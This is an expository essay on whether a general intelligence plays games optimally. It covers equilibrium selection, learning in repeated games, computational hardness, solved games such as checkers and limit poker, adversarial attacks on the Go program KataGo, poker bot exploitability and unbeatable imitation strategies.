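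Games with several equilibria are a harder case for this definition. As in Nash's example of two players who need to pick the same option, even perfect reasoning about the rules doesn't settle which equilibrium to choose, and sometimes the better equilibrium is also the riskier one. In a standard example, two hunters each decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare. A hare is worth 3 to a hunter, who can catch one alone. A stag is worth 4 to each hunter, but catching it takes both, and a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt the stag with probability *q* expects 4*q* from the stag and 3 from the hare, so the stag is better only if *q* is above 3/4. The rules of the game don't determine *q*. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1988), in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*,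 proposed rational principles for choosing and gave priority to the equilibrium that is better for everyone, here the stag. Harsanyi later dropped that principle and relied on a comparison of risks, which favours the hare. Since even a leading theorist changed his answer, "the rational choice" is unlikely to pick out one move that every general intelligence would make.

People who build chess programs distinguish two meanings of optimal play, even though chess is a two-player zero-sum game and the minimax theorem therefore gives a player a strategy that is good against everyone. In online comments, cosmobobak, the pseudonymous developer of what they describe as the twelfth-strongest chess engine, set out both meanings. In the first, a perfect player never makes a move that worsens the theoretical result, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest. In the second, a perfect player plays a best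 response to its actual opponent, maximising its expected score (the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw).

cosmobobak says that chess is a draw with perfect play, which is generally believed, although nobody has proved it. At the starting position, the first of the two perfect players would rate nearly every move as equally good, because nearly all of them preserve the draw, and Stockfish could easily draw against it. The second would steer towards positions that Stockfish handles badly, and would even play a losing move if it knew that Stockfish would miss the refutation. cosmobobak expects the second player to beat Stockfish, and thinks the two players' ratings against Stockfish would probably differ by thousands of points, on a scale where a 400-point lead means scoring about 91%. These are an experienced programmer's guesses, since neither player exists, but the choice between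 playing safe and exploiting the opponent is the same as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Predicting someone who is predicting you

Perhaps the players could learn about each other by playing the same game repeatedly. Suppose each starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by the rules of probability, and always chooses the best response to its current beliefs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993) proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that play then comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided each player's initial beliefs give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using.

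Game theorists call that condition a grain of truth. It is hard to satisfy in practice, because the other players' strategies are themselves best responses to beliefs. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player believes that the other has a strategy of the form "cooperate until round *t*, or until I am betrayed, and defect from then on", with some probability for each value of *t*. The best response is to cooperate until the other's defection looks close enough, then defect for good. This strategy has the same form, so both players have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or, after some point, defecting forever. If each player also considers tit-for-tat possible (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move), the best response is no longer among the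 strategies they consider, and the guarantee no longer holds.

John Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this problem arises in a wide family of repeated games. The idea is easiest to see in matching pennies, where two players show coins at the same time. Suppose that neither player randomizes, that Ann wins when the coins match, and that she can learn to predict every strategy in some large set. Her best response is a definite plan. If the set is rich enough to contain that plan, it should also contain the simple variant "show the opposite of whatever Ann's plan shows". If Bob uses this variant, Ann loses every round. But Ann can learn to predict Bob, so she should eventually start matching him, which means that her plan wasn't a best response. In the games Nachbar studied, when players can learn to predict everything in a set of this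 sort, their best responses fall outside it, so each player is predicting opponents unlike the one it faces.

AIXI, the agent that defines perfect intelligence for one player, has this problem. It considers only environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer can simulate AIXI. It therefore has no correct hypothesis about an environment that contains a second AIXI.

Leike and colleagues found a way round this with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes two problems the device has to overcome. If program A simulates program B to predict it, and B simulates A, neither ever finishes. And if a procedure could always predict a program's output, someone could write a program that asks for its own forecast and does the opposite. The oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than *p*?",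 and the program may itself consult the oracle. When the true probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random. The program that defies its own forecast then causes no contradiction. It asks whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, the oracle gives each answer half the time, and the program therefore outputs 1 half the time and 0 half the time.

This is the same equal mixing that protects a player in matching pennies. Using such an oracle, Leike and colleagues constructed a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. Agents of equal power can then reason about each other consistently. If they all know the rules of the game, they can all play optimally at once, and their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends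 the construction beyond two-way choices and uses it to design an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour.

The solution is impressive, but it has limits that are a problem for the simple definition. No ordinary program can replace the oracle exactly. A program can approximate it by producing a series of answers that eventually settle near the right one, but nobody can tell when they have settled. And if the agents have to learn the game as well as each other's habits, a grain of truth is no longer enough. Leike and colleagues describe two agents that play matching pennies without knowing that this is the game. The first agent wins when the coins match and repeatedly shows heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds. It could win all of them by always showing heads, and the second could also do much better. But each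 dogmatically believes that it will get zero reward forever if it changes, so both are acting optimally by the standards of probability theory.

Agents can escape by exploring at random. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks a hypothesis with probability equal to its current belief in it, then acts for a while as though it were true. If all the agents do this over the oracle's class of strategies, the probability that each is within any chosen margin of a best response approaches 1. The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes or which equilibrium they reach. The agents also learn only about situations that arise, so they may be unprepared for others.

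### What a computer can work out

The definition so far assumes unlimited thinking time. To study how much time perfect play needs, computer scientists have generalized chess and Go to larger boards. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play at chess on an *n*-by-*n* board takes time that grows exponentially with *n*, and J. M. Robson proved a similar result for Go under Japanese rules in 1983. These theorems rule out a shortcut that would keep working as the board grows, but they don't establish how hard perfect play is on ordinary boards. Chess on 64 squares has a finite number of positions, so a sufficiently large table could list the best move in each.

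Equilibria can also be hard to compute. For a two-player zero-sum game written out as a table of payoffs, standard methods find minimax strategies quickly, even if the table is large. (They don't help with chess, where the table would need a row for every complete strategy.) Once the players can gain or lose together, nobody knows a method that is fast for every table. Finding a Nash equilibrium belongs to a class of problems called PPAD, which provably have solutions but no known efficient general way to find them. A problem is complete for the class if a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) describes earlier proofs that finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for games with four players and then three, and proves the same for two. Most experts take completeness as strong evidence that no fast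 method exists, though it isn't a proof.

Asking for near-optimal play instead of optimal play is the usual way around this difficulty, but it helps only so much. In an approximate equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some fixed margin, finding one in a game with *n* options for each player takes roughly *n* to the power log *n* steps, assuming that the hardest problems in PPAD take exponential time. For 1,000 options, ignoring constants, this is about 10³⁰ steps, where a method that took *n*³ steps would need a billion. With more players, the number of payoffs a method may have to look up grows exponentially. These results don't make it hard to find a best response to opponents whose strategies are already known, which only requires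 comparing one's own options. They concern the harder problem of working out from the rules alone what a group of rational players should do.

For some games, no procedure can work out the winner from every position, however long it runs. *Magic* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) shows how to set up a legal game of Magic: The Gathering, a trading card game, in which the cards carry out the steps of any chosen computer program. The first player wins if the program eventually stops and doesn't win otherwise. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, so no procedure can tell who wins every such game. The construction uses tournament-legal decks of normal size and involves no luck or hidden cards. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) reports a similar construction for a newer card game.

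In the Magic position, every remaining move is compulsory, so both players necessarily play perfectly, yet nobody can work out the result in general. This creates a problem earlier in the game, when a player is deciding whether to steer towards such a position. No program, and presumably no person, can make that decision correctly in every case. A definition of general intelligence that required the best move in every possible game would therefore exclude every possible computer.

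Computational hardness does not imply that advanced AI must be weak, as *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, argues. Chess and Go both get steeply harder as they grow, Gwern points out, yet machines beat everyone at both. The essay responds to Ramez Naam, a technology writer who had argued that AI would hit diminishing returns because most interesting problems get harder in this way, and to Nathan Myhrvold, formerly of Microsoft, who had suggested that people who work on computationally hard problems need not fear for their jobs.

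According to the essay, this can happen because complexity theorems mostly concern the worst case and exact answers, while real problems are often milder and a good approximation will do. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. No known method does this quickly for every map, yet researchers have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly and have found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible. The theorems also ignore constant factors, so one agent can be a thousand times faster than another even if the time both need grows equally steeply with the size of the problem. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that robots wouldn't need to solve the hardest problems efficiently to defeat humanity, only to have better imperfect methods than ours. Small advantages also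 add up. From the 2016 ratings of Magnus Carlsen and a leading chess program, Gwern calculates that, ignoring draws, the program would win about 94% of games and 99.8% of five-game matches.

This is a good answer to Naam and Myhrvold, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in the definition. Gwern doesn't defend optimal play, arguing instead that an AI can be much better than people without it, and accepts that complexity theory shows that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. The travelling salesman problem also suits this argument better than a game would, because an opponent in a game may look for precisely the situations that a program handles worst. Gwern's discussion of sorting includes a case of this. Quicksort is usually faster than Merge sort, but an attacker who can choose the data can make it very slow. How much this matters depends on how easily an opponent can find the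 hard cases, which worst-case theorems don't measure.

### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard that takes these limits into account by comparing programs instead of moves. For a given machine, class of environments and way of scoring results, a program is bounded optimal if no other program that runs on that machine would do better on average in those environments. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one must be bounded optimal, even if nobody can identify it.

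A chess program with one second per move can't search the game to the end. The bounded-optimal program uses shortcuts and sometimes blunders, but no other program on the same machine would score better overall. It can miss the best move in a position, and even the best move the machine could have found there, because a program that does better in that position may do worse in many others.

Russell and Subramanian also argue that people can construct some bounded optimal programs and prove that they are bounded optimal, and they describe a family of designs for which this is feasible. They suggest that AI as a field could usefully be the study of bounded optimality, though they say this claim "may, or may not, stand the test of time". Because exact bounded optimality is fragile, and a trivial gain in speed elsewhere in the code can destroy it, they add a looser version. A program is asymptotically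 bounded optimal if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as the best program for the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments.

Legg and Hutter would object to including the machine in the definition. In *Universal Intelligence*, they write that an agent's efficiency is irrelevant to its intelligence, and that a gigantic table of precomputed answers would count as intelligent if it performed well. That position is reasonable for defining an ideal. But inferring how an actual AI will play requires a standard that an actual AI could meet, and AIXI is not one.

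General intelligence can be defined more modestly. A program is generally intelligent if its average performance over a wide, stated range of environments is close to the best any program could achieve on the same machine. Using this definition requires specifying the environments, including how the other players behave, the weight each environment gets, and how powerful the machine is. The definition does not guarantee good play in any particular game. A program with limited memory may have to give up some skill at chess to do better elsewhere, so on a small enough machine it could fully meet the definition and still lose to an ordinary chess program running on the same hardware.

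## Which players cannot be outplayed, and does superhuman strength make a player one of them?

A handful of games have programs that provably can't be outplayed, or that come so close that nobody could notice the difference. Each of these programs plays only one game. Most programs that became famous for beating human champions have no such proof, and researchers have found that some lose badly to opponents that an amateur could beat.

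### Games that researchers have solved

Checkers has about 500 billion billion positions (5 × 10²⁰), far too many to work backward through from the end of the game, as one can with tic-tac-toe. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) first calculated the result of best play for every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion of them. Then they searched forward from the opening until the lines of play reached those positions. Players must capture when they can, which clears pieces off the board quickly and shortens the search.

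The forward search could also skip most of the game, because proving that a player can at least draw requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. Schaeffer and colleagues had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves. Even so, the project ran from 1989 to 2007, with a break of a few years.

The resulting program never loses, whichever side it plays. Researchers call a game weakly solved when they have such a strategy for both sides from the opening position, and strongly solved when they have one for every position that can arise. Checkers is only weakly solved, so if the opponent makes a losing mistake, the proof doesn't necessarily show how to win, and the program could end up with only a draw.

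Before the proof, Marion Tinsley came closest to being an unbeatable checkers player. He dominated the game from the 1950s to the early 1990s, and ChessBase's *Perfection in checkers* counts seven losses in tens of thousands of games over 45 years. Schaeffer and colleagues count three losses from 1950 to 1991, which would make five with the two games he lost in 1992. He lost those two to Chinook, a program from Schaeffer's group, in a match he won with four wins and 33 draws. They drew all six games of a 1994 rematch before illness forced him to withdraw. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human player.

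Because checkers is a draw with perfect play, even a perfect opponent could have beaten Tinsley only in games where he made a losing mistake. His record suggests that such mistakes were rare, but it can't show exactly how rare, because it doesn't count the ones where his human opponent overlooked the winning reply.

Takizawa (2023) claims a similar result in *Othello is Solved*. In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over each other's. The game has about 10²⁸ positions, some 20 million times as many as checkers. Takizawa used a strong existing program to estimate the results of nearly three million positions with 50 empty squares, then picked out 2,587 that would together prove the game a draw if the estimates were right. Confirming those estimates meant solving about 1.5 billion positions from later in the game. Much of the work went into positions where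 one side already seemed to be winning comfortably, because even an obvious advantage has to be proved.

The Othello claim rests on one researcher's computation. Takizawa accepts that a hardware fault can't be ruled out, but considers it extremely unlikely to change the result, and has published the code and data so that others can check. Like the checkers proof, the program guarantees at least a draw, but it isn't guaranteed to take advantage of an opponent's blunder.

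Poker has hidden cards and luck, so a guarantee can only be about averages. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved*, studied the smallest version that people play competitively. "Heads-up" means there are two players, and "limit" means the rules fix the size of the bets and the number of raises. Their program, Cepheus, learned its strategy by playing against itself with CFR+, the algorithm that Timbers and colleagues used in their Leduc poker match. On each pass through the game, CFR+ calculates each action's regret, which is how much more the action would have earned than the strategy did at that point. Actions with more regret get more probability on the next pass. CFR+ never lets a regret fall below zero, so an action that has done badly for a long time comes back into use as soon as it proves useful. When both sides of a two-player zero-sum game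 keep their average regret low, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. Bowling and colleagues found that CFR+'s current strategies also approached one, and they stopped after 1,579 passes, which took 200 computers 68.5 days.

The final strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per game. Because this is above zero, Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved, and they define the word by what a human could detect. Suppose someone knows the most damaging strategy against Cepheus and plays it flawlessly, 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Over those 61 million games, they would win about 60,000 big blinds on average. But luck gives the total a standard deviation of nearly 40,000 big blinds, so they would have more than a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind.

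The guarantee holds only if the players take turns dealing, because the dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per game.

### Why the guarantee stops at two opposed players

All three proofs concern two-player zero-sum games. With a third player, an equilibrium strategy can fail to protect the player using it, even if the game is still zero-sum. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and if one coin differs from the other two, its owner pays 1 to each of the others. If everyone chooses at random with equal probability, this is an equilibrium and each player averages 0. But if two of them always match each other while the third keeps choosing at random, the third player will be the odd one out half the time and will lose 1 a round on average. If the pair also pick their shared side at random and keep it secret, the third player can't do better with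 any other strategy.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent can't gain by departing from equilibrium, and because the payoffs are exactly opposed, this means the player who keeps to equilibrium can't lose by it. With three players, one player's departure can take from the second and give to the third. The pair in the coin game don't have to conspire to do this. If both happen to show heads every time, a third player choosing at random loses just as much, until that player notices and shows heads too.

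In general-sum games, a player can still find the strategy with the best worst case, but it may be worth very little. In Nash's example, both players earn 1 if their choices match and each lose 10 if they don't. The safest strategy is to choose at random, which loses 4.5 on average whatever the other player does. This protects against an opponent who wants to mismatch, even though that opponent would lose 10 too. The two players always receive the same payoff, so both are unbeatable in the sense that neither can be outscored, however badly they play.

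Multiplayer poker shows that a program can be very strong without any guarantee that it is unbeatable. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented Pluribus, a program that beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em, in which players may bet as much as they have in front of them. Like Cepheus, Pluribus developed its strategy by playing against copies of itself. A theorem shows that this kind of training approaches an unbeatable strategy in the two-player game, but no such theorem covers six players, and the coin game shows that even an exact equilibrium might not be safe. Pluribus's wins are good evidence that it plays well against professionals who are each trying to win for themselves, but much weaker evidence about how it would do against five players who secretly shared their cards and split the winnings.

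### A superhuman Go program that loses to a bad player

Nobody has found an unbeatable strategy for Go, but the best programs are far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a program that strong is close to unbeatable, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

KataGo combines a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning with a search that looks ahead from the current position. The amount of search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move, and more visits make it stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

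Programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random play and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Since a beginner would lose every game against the full program, the adversary first faced early, weaker versions of KataGo and then stronger ones with more and more search. When looking ahead, it could query KataGo's network to find what KataGo would do in any position, but it had no access to the network's internals and no other advantage over an ordinary player.

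The first adversary exploited a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then modified KataGo so that it couldn't pass until passing was harmless, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the modified program, and the second adversary found a real weakness in KataGo's play. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, slowly surrounds the ring, and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the modified KataGo playing without search. At 4,096 visits, it won 95.7% of games against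 the modified KataGo and 97.3% against the original. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million. At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour for each move on a good home computer.

Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary itself loses to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors and an expert Go player, learned its method by studying its games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

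These results count against the idea that a player far better than us will also be efficient in Yudkowsky's sense, meaning that we can't improve on its choices. KataGo is far better at Go than any human. Yet amateurs can see that its ring of stones is in danger when KataGo's estimate puts it well ahead, and they would make the saving move. Deferring to KataGo in these positions would be a mistake.

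### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began teaching it about rings by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested whether this and two other defences could withstand adversaries trained specifically to beat them.

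In their second defence, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds, to try to exhaust the possible attacks. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that this made it good at evaluating local shapes but bad at evaluating large rings. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program around a vision transformer, which does not have that emphasis on neighbourhoods. They estimated that, with enough search, it played at the level of the top human players.

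All three defences failed, though not equally:

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
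| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. Nearly all the other successful attacks were variations on the ring that differed in its size, its position and the stones inside it. These variations look almost the same to a human and are equally easy to defend against. The trained networks seem to have had to learn each one separately, because learning to handle one did not prepare them for the next.

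The vision transformer's failure suggests that the convolutional design is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training instead. A program that only plays itself meets opponents that share its weaknesses, so it rarely encounters ring attacks, and its opponents never exploit its errors in judging them.

The defences gave some protection. At 4,096 visits, the nine-round version of KataGo beat the newly trained adversary in 96% of games, and the adversary had stopped improving by then. The newest KataGo network in the study dates from May 2024, and later ones have had more training against these positions. Tseng and colleagues think full protection may be possible with a large enough collection of attacks to train on, or a different training method. Their results show that superhuman strength doesn't guarantee full protection, and neither do the first few repairs an engineer would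 try.

### Good results and large flaws in poker

No-limit poker offers a second test, where we can put a number on the gap between winning and being safe from exploitation. The two-player version can have more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so no one can calculate a strategy's exploitability exactly. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) presents a way to find a lower bound on it with little computation.

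They wrote a simple opponent that can ask the bot how it would act with each of the 1,326 pairs of cards it could be holding. Whenever the bot acts, the opponent updates the probability of each pair. For example, if the bot would raise with a pair of aces and usually fold with a seven and a two, a raise makes the aces more likely. The opponent then picks the action that would earn the most if nobody bet again in that hand. This strategy is crude because it looks only one action ahead, but it is legal, so a worst-case opponent must be able to win at least as much.

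Lisý and Bowling ran the test on bots from the leading annual computer poker competition, including the second- and third-placed bots of 2016. A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand, because the two players alternate between putting in a whole big blind and half of one. Every competition bot they tested would lose more than 3,180 thousandths per hand to the opponent that best exploits it, more than four times as much as it would lose by always folding.

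None of this was visible in the competition, where less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand separated the top three bots in their matches. All the bots had similar flaws, and none was designed to look for them. Their programmers had made the game small enough to solve by treating similar hands as identical, and the test opponent exploited the differences the bots ignored. The competition also didn't rank the bots by how exploitable they were, since Act1, the least exploitable in the test, had lost to Slumbot there.

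Another bot in the test distinguished every hand, but its strategy covered only a few bet sizes. It won 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand when the test opponent kept to those sizes, and lost about 2,400 thousandths per hand when the opponent used others. Someone who saw only the first set of games would have thought the bot very safe.

Even an almost perfect opponent may not reveal how exploitable a player is. In limit hold'em, where exploitability can be calculated exactly, researchers later matched the nearly perfect Cepheus against older programs, including the 2008 version of Polaris, which had beaten human professionals that year. A worst-case opponent could win about 235 thousandths of a big blind per game from Polaris, but Cepheus won only about 22. Cepheus plays to avoid being exploited, so it doesn't look for a particular opponent's flaws. Beating known opponents, or losing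 only narrowly to excellent ones, therefore doesn't show that a player is hard to exploit.

### Strength that runs in circles

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Strength that runs in a circle like this, as in rock-paper-scissors, is called non-transitive. The claim that a more intelligent player wins depends partly on how common such circles are, because "more able" has a simple meaning only if players can be ranked.

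*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents a strategy's strength, and the width at each height shows how many strategies of about that strength beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because there are few ways to lose to everyone, and wide in the middle, where players have different styles that counter each other. It narrows again towards the top, where skill decides nearly every result.

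Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the circles in the middle can be very long. If each player can send the other *n* bits of information through its early moves while both can still win or lose, there is a circle of at least 2ⁿ strategies, in which each beats the one before it and the first beats the last. Roughly, each player uses its opening moves to signal which strategy it is following, and the player whose strategy is supposed to lose then loses on purpose. Tic-tac-toe allows enough messages for 47 strategies to beat each other in any pattern. Go has a circle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No sensible person would play these strategies, but they are a hazard for a program that learns by trying to beat its own earlier versions, because it can go round a circle without improving. This is one reason some developers train programs against a population of varied opponents.

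The evidence for the overall shape comes from data rather than proof. Czarnecki and colleagues report finding it in nine games. *JiangJun* (2023) found it in over 10,000 online matches of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), where the circles were most common among mid-rated players.

Wang and colleagues point out that their results don't fit the picture of a narrow top, which suggests that a strong enough player should have little to fear from anyone weaker. In the simplest mathematical version of the spinning top, strategies lie in layers, and everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one. Strategies that beat each other in a circle must then share a layer, which would put KataGo in the same layer as amateurs. The two findings are easier to reconcile if the narrow top describes the people who usually play. People who play Xiangqi online are trying to improve at the game, and hardly any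 of them have spent months learning to beat one particular opponent while neglecting the rest of it. Records of their games can show that ordinary strong players form a fairly clear order, but can't rule out that a specialist could upset it.

### How much practice the attacks needed

A superhuman machine with exploitable weaknesses may still be hard to beat for someone who meets it only once, in a contest that matters, and gets no practice games. Wang and colleagues could play a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked, which is almost as useful as being able to read its strategy. Even so, training their main adversary took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about six years. Go players had already used KataGo for years to practise and to analyse their games, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

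The machine also has one advantage in defence. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any attack that stays the same takes little computing, and in their nine rounds of training the attacking side used 18 times as much computing as the defending side. A program that learned from its losses might therefore fix each weakness soon after someone found it. Tseng and colleagues suggest programs that keep learning while under attack as a possible defence, but didn't test one.

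The reply is weaker when an attack works on more than one machine. With no further training, the KataGo adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. Humans did much better because they could adapt the idea as they played. The bot that Pelrine beat on the public server had no connection with his group. Other people have used the ring attack to beat several other leading programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. So attackers don't always need a copy of their opponent if they can practise on a program with the same weakness. These Go programs probably share it because their developers trained them in much the same way. A machine trained by an unfamiliar method might have flaws just as serious, but nobody would have had the chance to practise exploiting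 them.

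## How much can a cleverer player gain against a simpler one?

Unlimited practice against a fixed opponent turned a weak Go player into one that beats KataGo. In some other games, the same practice would help very little. Economists have found rules for these games that anyone could follow, and even a perfect reasoner who knows the rule in advance can get only slightly ahead of a player using it.

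### Copying whoever did better

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper got the idea for *Unbeatable Imitation* (2010) from an experiment in which people competed in a market game against computer programs with various learning rules. On average, the people easily beat every program except one, which copied whichever player had earned more in the previous round.

*Unbeatable imitation* (2012), the published version of the paper, calls the rule "imitate if better". It applies to repeated symmetric games, in which both players have the same actions and payoffs. The imitator can start with any action. If the opponent earned strictly more in the last round, the imitator switches to the opponent's last action. Otherwise it repeats its own.

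The opponent's relative payoff in a round is the opponent's payoff minus the imitator's, or Δ(*x*, *y*) = π(*x*, *y*) − π(*y*, *x*), where π(*x*, *y*) is what a player earns by choosing *x* against *y*. Duersch and colleagues assumed the toughest possible opponent, who is infinitely patient, never makes a mistake, knows the imitator's rule and first action, and wants only to get as far ahead as possible. They call the game a money pump if this opponent's total lead can grow without limit.

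In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can beat the imitator every round. If the imitator starts with rock, the opponent plays paper. The imitator then copies paper, so the opponent plays scissors, then rock, and so on. Duersch and colleagues proved that an opponent can exploit the imitator without limit if and only if the game contains a set of actions like rock, paper and scissors, where each action loses, in relative payoff, to another in the set.

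The proof starts from the fact that the opponent never needs to earn less than the imitator in any round. The imitator wouldn't copy a losing action, and the opponent could have tied by matching the imitator's action instead. Ties only delay the next win, so the opponent's best plan is an unbroken run of wins, after each of which the imitator adopts the action that just beat it. If the game has finitely many actions, an endless run must eventually repeat an action, and the actions in between form a loop in which each beats the one before. Without such a loop, the run must end. If there is a loop and the imitator starts on it, the opponent can win every round by playing the next action in the loop.

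A Cournot duopoly has no such loop. Two firms each choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. Suppose each firm can produce at most 6 units, the price is 12 minus total output, and production costs nothing. The imitator starts by producing 3 units, and the opponent produces one unit more than the imitator until it reaches the 6-unit limit.

| Round | Imitator's output | Opponent's output | Price | Imitator's profit | Opponent's profit | Opponent's total lead |
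|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

From round 4 the opponent can't increase its lead. It is already producing as much as it can, and if it produced less, it would earn less than the imitator. An opponent could instead produce 6 immediately, earning 18 to the imitator's 9, but its lead would also stop at 9.

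The opponent gives up profit to get that lead. If it had produced 3 in every round, the imitator would have stayed at 3 too, and each firm would have earned 18 a round forever. Instead, both earn nothing from round 4 onwards. If the imitator starts at 6, the opponent can never get it to move, because no output would earn the opponent more than the imitator earns in the same round. The opponent can then earn at most 9 a round, by producing 3, while the imitator earns 18. Duersch and colleagues cite a similar, earlier proof by Schipper that in markets with several firms, imitators end up earning more on average than firms that always choose the best reply to the last round.

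"Unbeatable" here means that the imitator doesn't fall far behind its opponent. Over a long game, a fixed lead of 9 is almost nothing per round. But the two players can tie at 18 or at 0, and the rule doesn't move them towards the higher score.

### Tit-for-tat and potential games

Tit-for-tat is simpler still, since it copies the opponent's last action whether or not that action did well. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2013) calls a rule "essentially unbeatable" if the opponent's total lead can never exceed the largest lead possible in a single round. The paper proves that tit-for-tat meets this standard in a symmetric two-player game if and only if the game is an exact potential game.

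An exact potential game has a single function of both players' actions, called the potential. Whenever one player alone changes action, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. For the duopoly above, the potential is 12*x* + 12*y* − *x*² − *y*² − *xy*. If both firms produce 3 and one of them moves to 4, its profit rises from 18 to 20, and the potential rises from 45 to 47.

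A symmetric two-player game has a potential exactly when each action can be given a fixed score so that a player's lead in any round is the difference between the two actions' scores. In the duopoly, output *x* has a score of 12*x* − *x*², which is 27 for an output of 3 and reaches its maximum of 36 at an output of 6. After the first round, tit-for-tat copies the opponent's previous action, so its score in each round is the opponent's score from the round before. These scores cancel in the opponent's total lead, leaving the opponent's latest score minus tit-for-tat's first. If tit-for-tat starts at 3, that lead can't exceed 36 − 27 = 9, however long they play.

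If no such scores exist, the opponent can profit by repeating some cycle of three actions. In one of Duersch and colleagues' examples, action C earns 10 more than B when they meet, C earns 1 more than A, and A earns 1 more than B. The last two differences would put C's score only 2 above B's, so no fixed scores fit. An opponent who plays B against tit-for-tat's A loses 1, then plays C against B and gains 10, then plays A against C and loses 1. The opponent gains 8 per cycle and can repeat it indefinitely. "Imitate if better" is safe in this game because nothing beats C, so an imitator that reaches C keeps playing it.

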